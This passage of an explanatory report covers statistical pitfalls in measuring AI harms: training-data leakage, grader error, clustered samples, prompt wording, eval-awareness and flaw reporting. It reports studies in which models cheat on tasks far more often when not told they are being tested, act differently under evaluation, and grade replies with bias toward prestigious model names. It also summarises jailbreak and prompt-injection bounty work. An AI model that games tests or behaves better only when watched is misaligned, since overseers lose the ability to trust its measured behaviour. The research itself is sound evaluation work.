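The original Llama 3.1 8B recovered 83 names, presumably by guessing common ones, and the fine-tuned version recovered 48. Without that baseline, the 48 names would look like leaks from the hospital's records. Fine-tuning increased the total for the smallest model, although the number of distinct names stayed the same and repeated training runs gave very different totals. These results are evidence of some memorisation in small models, but most of the recovered names could be guesses.

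### How far the results conflict

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk to privacy. Their evidence supports this for contact details on ordinary web pages, but it doesn't show that models can't memorise such details. Clues could not have revealed the nine random digits that Carlini and colleagues planted. Clues also can't explain why accuracy in *HUBBLE* rose with the number of copies, because Wei and colleagues assigned that number at random.

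The two sets of results are compatible if most people's contact details appear only a few times in the training data. Luo and colleagues did not report how often each detail appeared. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia's extraction rate for phone numbers rose with repetition, which is consistent with this explanation. The high rates that Subramani and colleagues found for email addresses are harder to interpret because they could come from repeated text, such as email signatures, or from names and domains in the prompts.

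Staufer's rates are probably higher because of the type of information tested. A politician's occupation appears in many differently worded documents, and *HUBBLE* shows that models can learn facts from varied wording. There are also fewer plausible occupations than phone numbers. A model could therefore state many facts about someone's career correctly without being able to produce their phone number.

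### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The tester already has the record, so the test reveals only whether it was included, but that alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

A simple method uses the probability that the model gives to the record, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Success is again usually measured by the AUROC, here the probability that the method ranks a random training record as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on text containing email addresses, and nearly all the AUROCs were between 0.50 (chance) and 0.60. They reversed any AUROC below 0.5, so random guessing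 would average slightly above 0.5.

*HUBBLE* shows how much the result depends on repetition. The table gives the simple method's scores on biographies for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 |
| All planted biographies together | 0.692 |

Wei and colleagues could attribute these differences to training because the model was trained on a random selection of the biographies. If a tester instead compares old web pages with new ones, a method can appear to work just by recognising dates and recent events.

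### Differential privacy

Extraction and membership tests give a lower limit on the risk, because a better attack may succeed where they failed. Differential privacy gives an upper limit, which the developer sets during training. The training software restricts how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to every adjustment. For any possible outcome, such as the model producing a particular phone number, the method guarantees that

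$$P(\text{outcome with the record}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome without the record}) + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more protection. Suppose a developer trains a model with $\varepsilon = 6$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, and one training record contains nine random digits. If the model were trained without that record, a single attempt to get the digits would have a one in a billion chance of success. With the record, the chance is at most 403 in a billion plus one in 100,000, or roughly one in 96,000. But if the detail were an email address that the model could guess 10% of the time without the record, the formula would give an upper limit above 100%, which provides no protection.

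The standard differential privacy guarantee covers one training record, but a person may appear in many. For someone with ten records, the effective $\varepsilon$ rises from 6 to 60, which is practically no guarantee.

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries with these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They recovered an average of 27 names across repeated runs, compared with 46 after ordinary fine-tuning and 25 from the original model. Differential privacy seems to have removed most of the increase caused by fine-tuning, though the totals varied too much between runs to be sure. The quality score for the follow-up plans fell slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701.

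The benefit was less consistent in other tests. When the researchers sampled 32 replies per prompt, the private version of the 1B model produced more correct names than the ordinary one, 1,109 against 849. For Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding, the totals were 50 against 48. These results fit the guarantee, which limits the effect of a single record but does not stop a model from guessing common names. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments on planted secrets, which are much harder to guess, differential privacy was the only defence that eliminated memorisation, though it made the model somewhat less useful.

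### Average rates and individual risk

An average leakage rate can be tiny even when some people's data is very likely to be exposed. Suppose a model's training data contains a million people's phone numbers. If a suitable prompt has a 90% chance of extracting each of ten people's numbers and almost no chance of extracting anyone else's, the average rate is about 0.0009%. That figure is accurate for the whole population but doesn't reflect the risk to those ten people.

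Greedy decoding can sharpen the contrast between the overall rate and the rate for a single prompt. Luo and colleagues found a rate of 0.23% for phone numbers, which corresponds to 118 numbers. Because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, the rate for each of those 118 prompts is effectively 100%. Many of these successes were probably guesses, but a correct guess can also expose someone's number.

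The AUROC does not show individual risk, for the same reason. If a method identified 1% of training records with certainty and did no better than chance on the rest, its score would be 0.505. In *HUBBLE*, the combined score is 0.692, even though the scores for biographies with at least 64 copies are perfect. A more informative report would give the number of people whose risk exceeds a stated level, or the share of training records that a method can identify while wrongly flagging very few unseen ones.

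A tester can't identify the people at greatest risk only by counting how often their details appear in the training data. In the discharge summaries, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers used a learning rate about ten times higher. To assess one person's risk, a tester has to run the test on that person's details, with several prompts and a baseline for guessing.

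## Errors from graders, samples and definitions

A tester can run thousands of prompts, calculate the confidence interval correctly and still publish a misleading rate of harm. The grader may have mislabelled many of the replies, or the replies may contain much less information than the tester would expect from so many. The test may also measure something other than the harm people are worried about.

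### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true rate of harmful replies is $\theta$, the grader's flags consist of the harmful replies it catches and the acceptable ones it flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

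Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 500 of 10,000 replies, or 5%, the corrected rate of harmful replies is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. Roughly 207 of the flagged replies are harmful and 293 are acceptable, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The grader also misses about 23 harmful replies.

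As in AILuminate, false flags can make models look more alike than they are. If a new version of the model halved the true rate, the observed rate would fall only from 5% to 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above it. For this grader the threshold is 23%, so observed rates will overstate any rare harm.

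Developers often report only how often a grader agrees with people, which is not enough to make the correction. In the example, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human checker on 97.7% of replies.

People estimate sensitivity and specificity by labelling some replies that the model has also graded, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the tester checked the grader on 100 harmful and 100 acceptable replies, the interval around the 2.3% would run from zero to about 5.4%. With 2,000 acceptable replies instead of 100, it would run from 1.3% to 3.3%. Specificity matters more here because nearly all the replies are acceptable. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human labelling, people would label about ten acceptable replies for every harmful one in this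 case.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these figures to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-match rate from about 1% to 9%, so the study included this uncertainty in its intervals. It also had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate across all the pairs.

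For rare harms, it may be better to rely on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a fixed number of human labels to correct a model grader gives a more precise estimate than using them to estimate the rate directly. If people label a random sample and the true rate is 2%, the grader needs sensitivity and specificity of about 98% or more. They also tested seven graders on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough for that task.

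### When the correction makes things worse

A grader may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large. Correcting both results with the same values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

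The correction failed because Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. This value was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. A different method using separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models.

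A grader can be worse than chance. In Cherif (2026), *HalluScan*, three of six methods for detecting hallucinations, including a language-model judge, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. A tester who hadn't checked the grader would have concluded that the correct answers were the ones more likely to be hallucinated. The answers came from very small models, so the problem may not occur with stronger models.

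Knowing which model wrote an answer can also bias a grader. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rate replies that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to replies attributed to more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, so removing the names is safer.

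### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. But the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed in only 71% to 77% of cases, and the choice of procedure can change the result.

In an invented example, three people each grade the same 1,000 replies. All three flag 10 replies, exactly two flag another 15, and only one flags another 40. The rate of harm is 1% if all three must flag a reply, 2.5% if a majority is enough and 6.5% if one flag is enough. A tester who reports only the majority verdict hides this range.

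More graders won't help if they disagree about what they are looking for. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts. The choice of graders also matters, because specialists in language may be better at spotting particular patterns of speech, while members of the group in question may recognise insults that others miss.

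### Repeated and related prompts

Repeated replies to one prompt are not independent, but they are not always identical either. The design effect, a standard formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the number by which to divide the count of replies:

$$1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With ten replies to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 replies give as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be 1.9 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

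Rewording a prompt doesn't create an independent one either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests, but they are variations on 60 originals. It runs each request ten times and averages the results. To allow for the remaining similarity, it adds a term to the ordinary standard error, $SE$:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i \ne j \text{ in } c}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)}$$

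Here $s_i$ is the score on request $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score, $n$ is 600, and each cluster $c$ contains the variations on one original. If variations on the same original tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

Another method is to draw whole clusters at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the overall rate varies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) did this for 15 tasks with five attempts at each. Treating every attempt as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*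 (2026), counting every generated text separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. This mistake doesn't change the estimated rate, so a reader can't detect it from the rate alone.

These methods become unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using the standard intervals for small evaluations, and tries a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

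The US government has begun to publish guidance on these questions. NIST's statistical guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends that testers state their assumptions and consider a mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. When NIST applied a mixed model to results from 22 language models, it got narrower intervals for the wider population of questions than simple averages gave. The model requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, though testers can check some of them. A separate NIST draft, whose recommendations are voluntary, covers the whole process of automated testing, from choosing a test to reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

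### Chance findings from many comparisons

A tester who makes enough comparisons will find differences that aren't there. If an auditor compares 20 groups with a reference group, and none of them differs from it, each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Ranking ten models means comparing 45 pairs, of which two or three would look different by chance if all ten models were equally good.

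The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result is significant only if chance would produce it at most 0.25% of the time. This makes real disparities harder to detect. For a lender with 1,000 applicants in each group and an approval rate of about 50%, the smallest significant gap would rise from about 4.4 percentage points to 6.8. An auditor can avoid some of this loss by choosing a few comparisons in advance, or by retesting a surprising gap on new data. Readers cannot make the correction if an auditor runs 20 comparisons and publishes only the significant one.

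### The wording of the test

Changing a few words in a prompt can shift a result more than the effect a tester wants to measure, as can the order of candidates in a hiring audit. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would fund the good cause. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias shrank for almost every model they retested. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

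A confidence interval from a single wording doesn't include the variation between wordings. Suppose five reasonable wordings of a test give harm rates of 1.2%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.6% and 4.4%. A tester who used only the first, with 10,000 replies, would report an interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%, which excludes all the other results. It is better to spread the same number of replies over many wordings and report how much the rate varies between them. When comparing groups or models, the tester should use the same set of wordings for each.

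### Models that suspect a test

Models can recognise some hiring audits as tests, and the giraffe experiment suggests that this can change their answers. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks and found that safety tests made them look less safe than they were. All six handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles correctly less often in the tests than in comparable real use.

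Telling the models the right purpose of the evaluation and telling them a wrong one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, so suspicion of a test did not seem to be enough to cause the gap. The gap was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it mistakes the test's purpose and tries to pass a different test.

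Other results show models behaving better when told of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Both this line and the sentence in the giraffe experiment hint at the purpose of the test by mentioning the model's behaviour, so these results may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen.

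Since the effect can go either way, a tester can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the test result. Looking for suspicion in a model's written reasoning is not a complete solution either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such statements had little connection with behaviour. Testers can make the test harder to recognise, as OpenAI does by having new models continue real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* gives models' awareness of tests as one reason for that method. Comparing test results with behaviour after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did, shows how large the remaining gap is, but only once people are using the model.

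### From a concept to a number

Even with a perfect grader and a large, varied sample, a tester can get a precise number for the wrong thing. Wallach and colleagues use a framework from the social sciences to show where this can happen. The tester starts with a broad concept that people understand in different ways, such as text that demeans social groups. The tester then writes an explicit definition, which says which groups to include and what features make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Finally, the tester builds a test, such as instructions for people or software to count those features, and applies it to a sample of replies to get a number.

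Suppose software checks a million replies and finds comparisons of people to animals in 2,000 of them. The rate is 0.20%, with a confidence interval from 0.191% to 0.209%. But the definition leaves out slurs, an omission that Wallach and colleagues use to illustrate a faulty definition. A model that often used slurs but never compared anyone to an animal would score zero. This error would remain even if the software counted perfectly, and checking another million replies would only narrow the interval.

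Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without explicitly defining the concept. A written definition lets people debate whether it captures the harm separately from whether the test fits it. It also lets people without technical training take part in the first debate. For example, disabled people might object that the list of demeaning features leaves out calling them "inspirational", which they could not easily discover from the software.

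A tester can also compare the results with other evidence. If demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, a model with a higher score should attract more complaints. If the scores nearly match those from a test of general hostility, the test for demeaning text may be detecting angry language whether or not it demeans a group. Neither check is conclusive, since a faulty test can still produce plausible results.

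Memorisation raises the same problem. A tester has to choose a passage length, a choice that changed the results on Wikipedia, and decide what counts as a copy. Wallach and colleagues ask whether a translation is a near-copy and what kinds of deliberate attack a test should include.

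## How vulnerability testing works, and where graded harms depart from it

Software security testers rarely have to settle arguments like these about definitions and samples. They only have to show that someone can do something the system is supposed to prevent, such as reading another customer's files. Software companies and independent researchers have spent about 30 years developing a routine for reporting and repairing such vulnerabilities. Some AI researchers want a similar routine for graded harms, but several of its steps work differently when the harm is measured as a rate.

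### From a demonstration to a retest

The person who finds a vulnerability first demonstrates it by recording the software version, the settings, the exact input and what happens. The finder sends this privately to the software's maintainers, who try the same steps on their own copy. If they get the same result, they have reproduced the vulnerability. In coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the details only after the maintainers have had enough time to repair the software.

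The weakness also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. MITRE, an American non-profit, manages the catalogue and lets other organisations assign numbers for their own products. One of these is the project behind PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-7262* (2026), a record on the site of Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, the project reserved that number on 28 April 2026 and published the entry on 10 May. Cattell and colleagues explain that a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also lists the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score.

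The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the basic score is

$$6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr] + E$$

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. (If all three are 0, the whole score is 0.) $E$ measures how easy the attack is. It reaches its maximum of 3.89 when an attacker can act over the internet, without special conditions, an account or any help from a user. If all three kinds of damage are high as well, the first part is 5.87 and the score is 9.8, which counts as critical. If the attacker can only crash the system, the first part is 3.60 and the score is 7.5.

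Next, the maintainers write a patch, a change to the code that removes the weakness. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers patched two critical vulnerabilities after two months of work with outside companies. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif had found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, had independently found both. The vulnerabilities did not stay completely secret, as several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a vulnerability first.

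Finally, someone runs the original demonstration on both the old and patched versions. If it still works on the old version and fails on the patched one, the patch has closed that route. Developers often keep the demonstration as an automatic test to detect whether a later change reopens the weakness. The retest shows clearly whether the reported vulnerability has been fixed, though the program may have others.

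### The same steps for a graded harm

The table compares this routine with measuring a graded harm, such as a chatbot's rate of false statements or a lender's gap in approvals.

| | Vulnerability | Graded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One demonstration that others can reproduce | A rate, gap or probability, usually from many outputs |
| Choice of inputs | The tester looks for any input that works | The tester samples inputs that represent the use in question |
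| Baseline | The rule that the system should enforce | The value expected without the harm, such as a gap of zero or the rate of correct guesses |
| Result | Found or not found, with a severity score if found | An estimate with a confidence interval |
| Repair | A patch that removes the weakness | Retraining, a filter, a different cut-off or a narrower use, any of which may only lower the rate |
| What a retest shows | Whether the reported route still works | Whether the rate has fallen, and by how much |

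The choice of inputs matters most when testers report only the attempts that succeeded. A security tester can leave failed attempts out of a report without weakening it, but someone who asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and reports only the one false answer omits the other 999 results, which readers need to estimate how often the chatbot answers falsely.

Retesting one reported example is also much less informative for a graded harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt 2% of the time. A user reports it, the developer retrains the model, and ten new replies to the prompt are all safe. The original model would also have given ten safe replies 82% of the time. If the 2% rate is instead measured over all prompts, and the developer hopes to have halved it, a tester needs about 2,300 random replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer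 might also have taught the model to refuse only the reported prompt, in which case every retest of that prompt would be safe even though the overall rate had stayed almost the same.

Graded measurement does have one advantage, which is that even a random sample with no bad replies puts an upper limit on their rate. A security tester who searches for a month and finds nothing can't put a comparable limit on how many vulnerabilities remain.

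### Flaws as a wider category

Cattell and colleagues proposed the term "flaw" because many problems with AI models do not fit the definition of a vulnerability. Everybody expects a model to make some mistakes, so people have to judge most mistakes together, in a fair sample, before calling them a problem.

Cattell and colleagues found only two entries in the CVE catalogue that MITRE recognised as concerning machine-learning systems. One was a conventional security failure, in which an attacker could use a language model to run code on someone else's computer. The other concerned an email filter that an attacker might be able to copy, a flaw whose importance was harder to judge. Researchers who found a way past a commercial malware detector got an official vulnerability note but no CVE number.

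Repairs are harder to check as well. Many companies offer their models only as an online service and can change them without telling users which version they are getting. After a repair, an outsider can no longer run the old model to confirm that the problem existed.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a report of bias is valid. Suppose an independent auditor confirms that a model treats several groups equally, and someone later reports that it disadvantages a group the auditor never examined. If the report is right, members of that group need to know. But it may rest on an unrepresentative set of examples. A vendor could also dismiss a valid report by saying that the errors are within the normal rate, without publishing the data needed to check this.

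Cattell and colleagues want developers to document what a model is for and what it should not do, so that people can check its behaviour against a stated standard. Under their proposal, automated checks would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes between reporters and vendors.

### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried out flaw reporting on OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-day event, in which 495 participants prepared 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, acted as the vendor. To win a bounty, a participant had to show that a flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the model's documentation. The organisers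 had deliberately filled that documentation with claims no model could meet.

The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant had shown only one example of a known type of failure. One example is often enough in ordinary security work, the field many participants came from. But OLMo's developers already knew that its safeguards sometimes failed, and one more failure did not show that they failed more often than the documentation implied.

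Evidence like that in this invented example would have been more convincing. If the documentation implies that a filter misses fewer than 10% of requests for one kind of harmful content, and a participant shows that it misses 30 of 100 representative requests, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 22% to 40%. The whole interval is above 10%, so the result contradicts the documentation.

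During the first day, the panel introduced two levels of bounty, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. This kept people motivated, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce single prompts that got past the safeguards. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for such prompts. One security engineer who had relied on them was frustrated, but he went on to document more general failures and earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

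The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could run 300 prompts and present the 30 failures as the whole test. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The software also lacked a way for participants to label each reply as safe or harmful, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable feature to add.

A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although the documentation implied that the model could be used for this. The panel repaired the flaw by rewriting the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who have cited invented cases in court filings, though they do not measure the effect. The change did not make the model more accurate,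 so anyone who ignored the new documentation faced the same risk.

One weakness of defining a flaw by the developer's stated intent is that the developer can remove a flaw by promising less, even if people keep using the model the same way and suffer the same harm. McGregor and colleagues discuss a stricter approach, in which the developer lists the uses a model is suitable for and treats all others as unsupported. That would at least stop a developer from claiming that a model can do everything and then withdrawing the claim one use at a time.

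### A shared form for reporting flaws

Someone who finds a flaw today may have trouble working out where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many forms did not ask for details that developers need to reproduce a problem. Most asked only for the model's name, although a company may offer the same model in several versions, through its own website and inside other companies' products.

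Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw involves an attacker or has already hurt anyone. A reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report, because even possessing such material or submitting it as evidence may be illegal.

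The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Sending it to several developers is useful because the same flaw often affects models from different companies, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Longpre's team has tested prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

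Even a good form depends on the evidence people enter. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that any report about a model's outputs include statistics on how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts. Measuring that rate takes more work than taking a screenshot. A user who has received one harmful reply may have neither the time nor the skill to do it, so someone else would have to combine many such reports or run the test.

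### What AI companies accept

Companies' bounty rules show which problems they are willing to treat like vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, counted how often the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors accepted or excluded particular issues. The table gives some of the results. "Model extraction" here means stealing the model itself, not getting it to reproduce its training text. "Prompt injection" means hijacking a model through instructions in the text it reads, and "jailbreaking" means getting around its safeguards.

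| Issue | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages have very small denominators, so the order of the table is more informative than the exact figures. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mention AI issues in their policies, and 96 have no public way to report a vulnerability. The 90% for model extraction means nine acceptances out of ten mentions, so no more than about 3% of all the vendors explicitly accept such reports. For hallucination, the study's introduction gives 17%, but the counts give one in seven, or 14%. Dividing by the six exclusions instead of all seven mentions would give 17%. One more acceptance in place of an exclusion would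 double the share to 29%.

The vendors' reasons for excluding an issue closely match the steps of the vulnerability routine. Eight said the issue had no demonstrable impact, seven that it was expected behaviour, five that nobody could reliably reproduce it, and two that they could not patch it. Amazon, for example, described hallucination as a matter of responsible use with no clear effect on security. These reasons explain why a report would be hard to process but do not show that the harm is small. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving these vendors and found that most concerned content safety. The harms that most often become public are therefore among those that bounty programmes are least likely to accept.

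In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty programme for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The hijack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm and that a specific step would fix.

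The 50% rule applies a cut-off to what a traditional bounty programme would treat as a yes or no. The announcement does not specify how many attempts a reporter must make, which affects who passes. A hijack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of failing to reach five. With 100 attempts, the 40% hijack would pass only about 3% of the time.

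Such a cut-off saves OpenAI from chasing results that its staff can't reproduce, but it doesn't measure danger. A hijack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once against ten similar users, which could be very serious if the agent has access to their email or bank accounts.

### Severity is graded too

The contrast between vulnerabilities and graded harms is less sharp than the table suggests, because CVSS scores are also a matter of degree and depend on weights that people chose. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7261* (2026), an entry on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives one weakness in PHP a score of 9.8 (critical) under version 3 of CVSS and 6.3 (medium) under version 4.0. The gap could come from the change of method or from different judgements about the same weakness.

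A severity score also does not show how likely an attack is. New CVEs for the year had passed 100,000 by November 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a vulnerability, whether their own systems are exposed, and what an attack would cost them. Few vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. Google's researchers counted 141 that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), while monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. NIST (2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, can no longer analyse every entry it receives. Since April, it has added details promptly only to the entries it considers most important, and it no longer routinely gives its own score when the submitter has provided one.

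But the two scores for PHP reflect a disagreement about how serious the weakness is, not whether it exists. For a graded harm, the degree is usually part of the evidence that there is a problem at all. A disparity in a lender's model, for example, is itself a gap, so proving that it exists requires measuring it.

### Whether only the violated security property matters

Some researchers think that AI needs no special category. In the view that Piao and colleagues describe, the test is whether someone has violated a security property, regardless of the mechanism. A command that makes a system leak private data has exposed a vulnerability, whether it exploits a database error or the way a language model interprets text. Vendors seem to find this approach easy to apply. They accepted 29 of the 32 AI problems that their policies defined by the security goal at stake, such as preventing unauthorised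 access.

This view works well for a hijacked agent. A user whose private files go to a stranger has lost the same thing whatever the cause, and the company's rule that strangers must not receive users' files does not need to include a rate.

A security property that a single output can violate works poorly for falsehoods and disparities. Every current model would break a rule that a chatbot must never say anything false, and the rule would not distinguish a model that is wrong once in ten answers from one that is wrong once in a thousand. A more useful rule would allow false statements in, for example, no more than 1% of answers to a given type of question. Checking it would require a sample, a grader and a confidence interval, so the security property would become a graded measure with a cut-off.

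### When attack success rates can be compared

Security testing of AI models also produces rates. An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour that a grader judges successful. Like any worst-case test, it does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour. If two rates measure comparable things, comparing them may still show which of two models is easier to attack, or which of two attacks is more effective.

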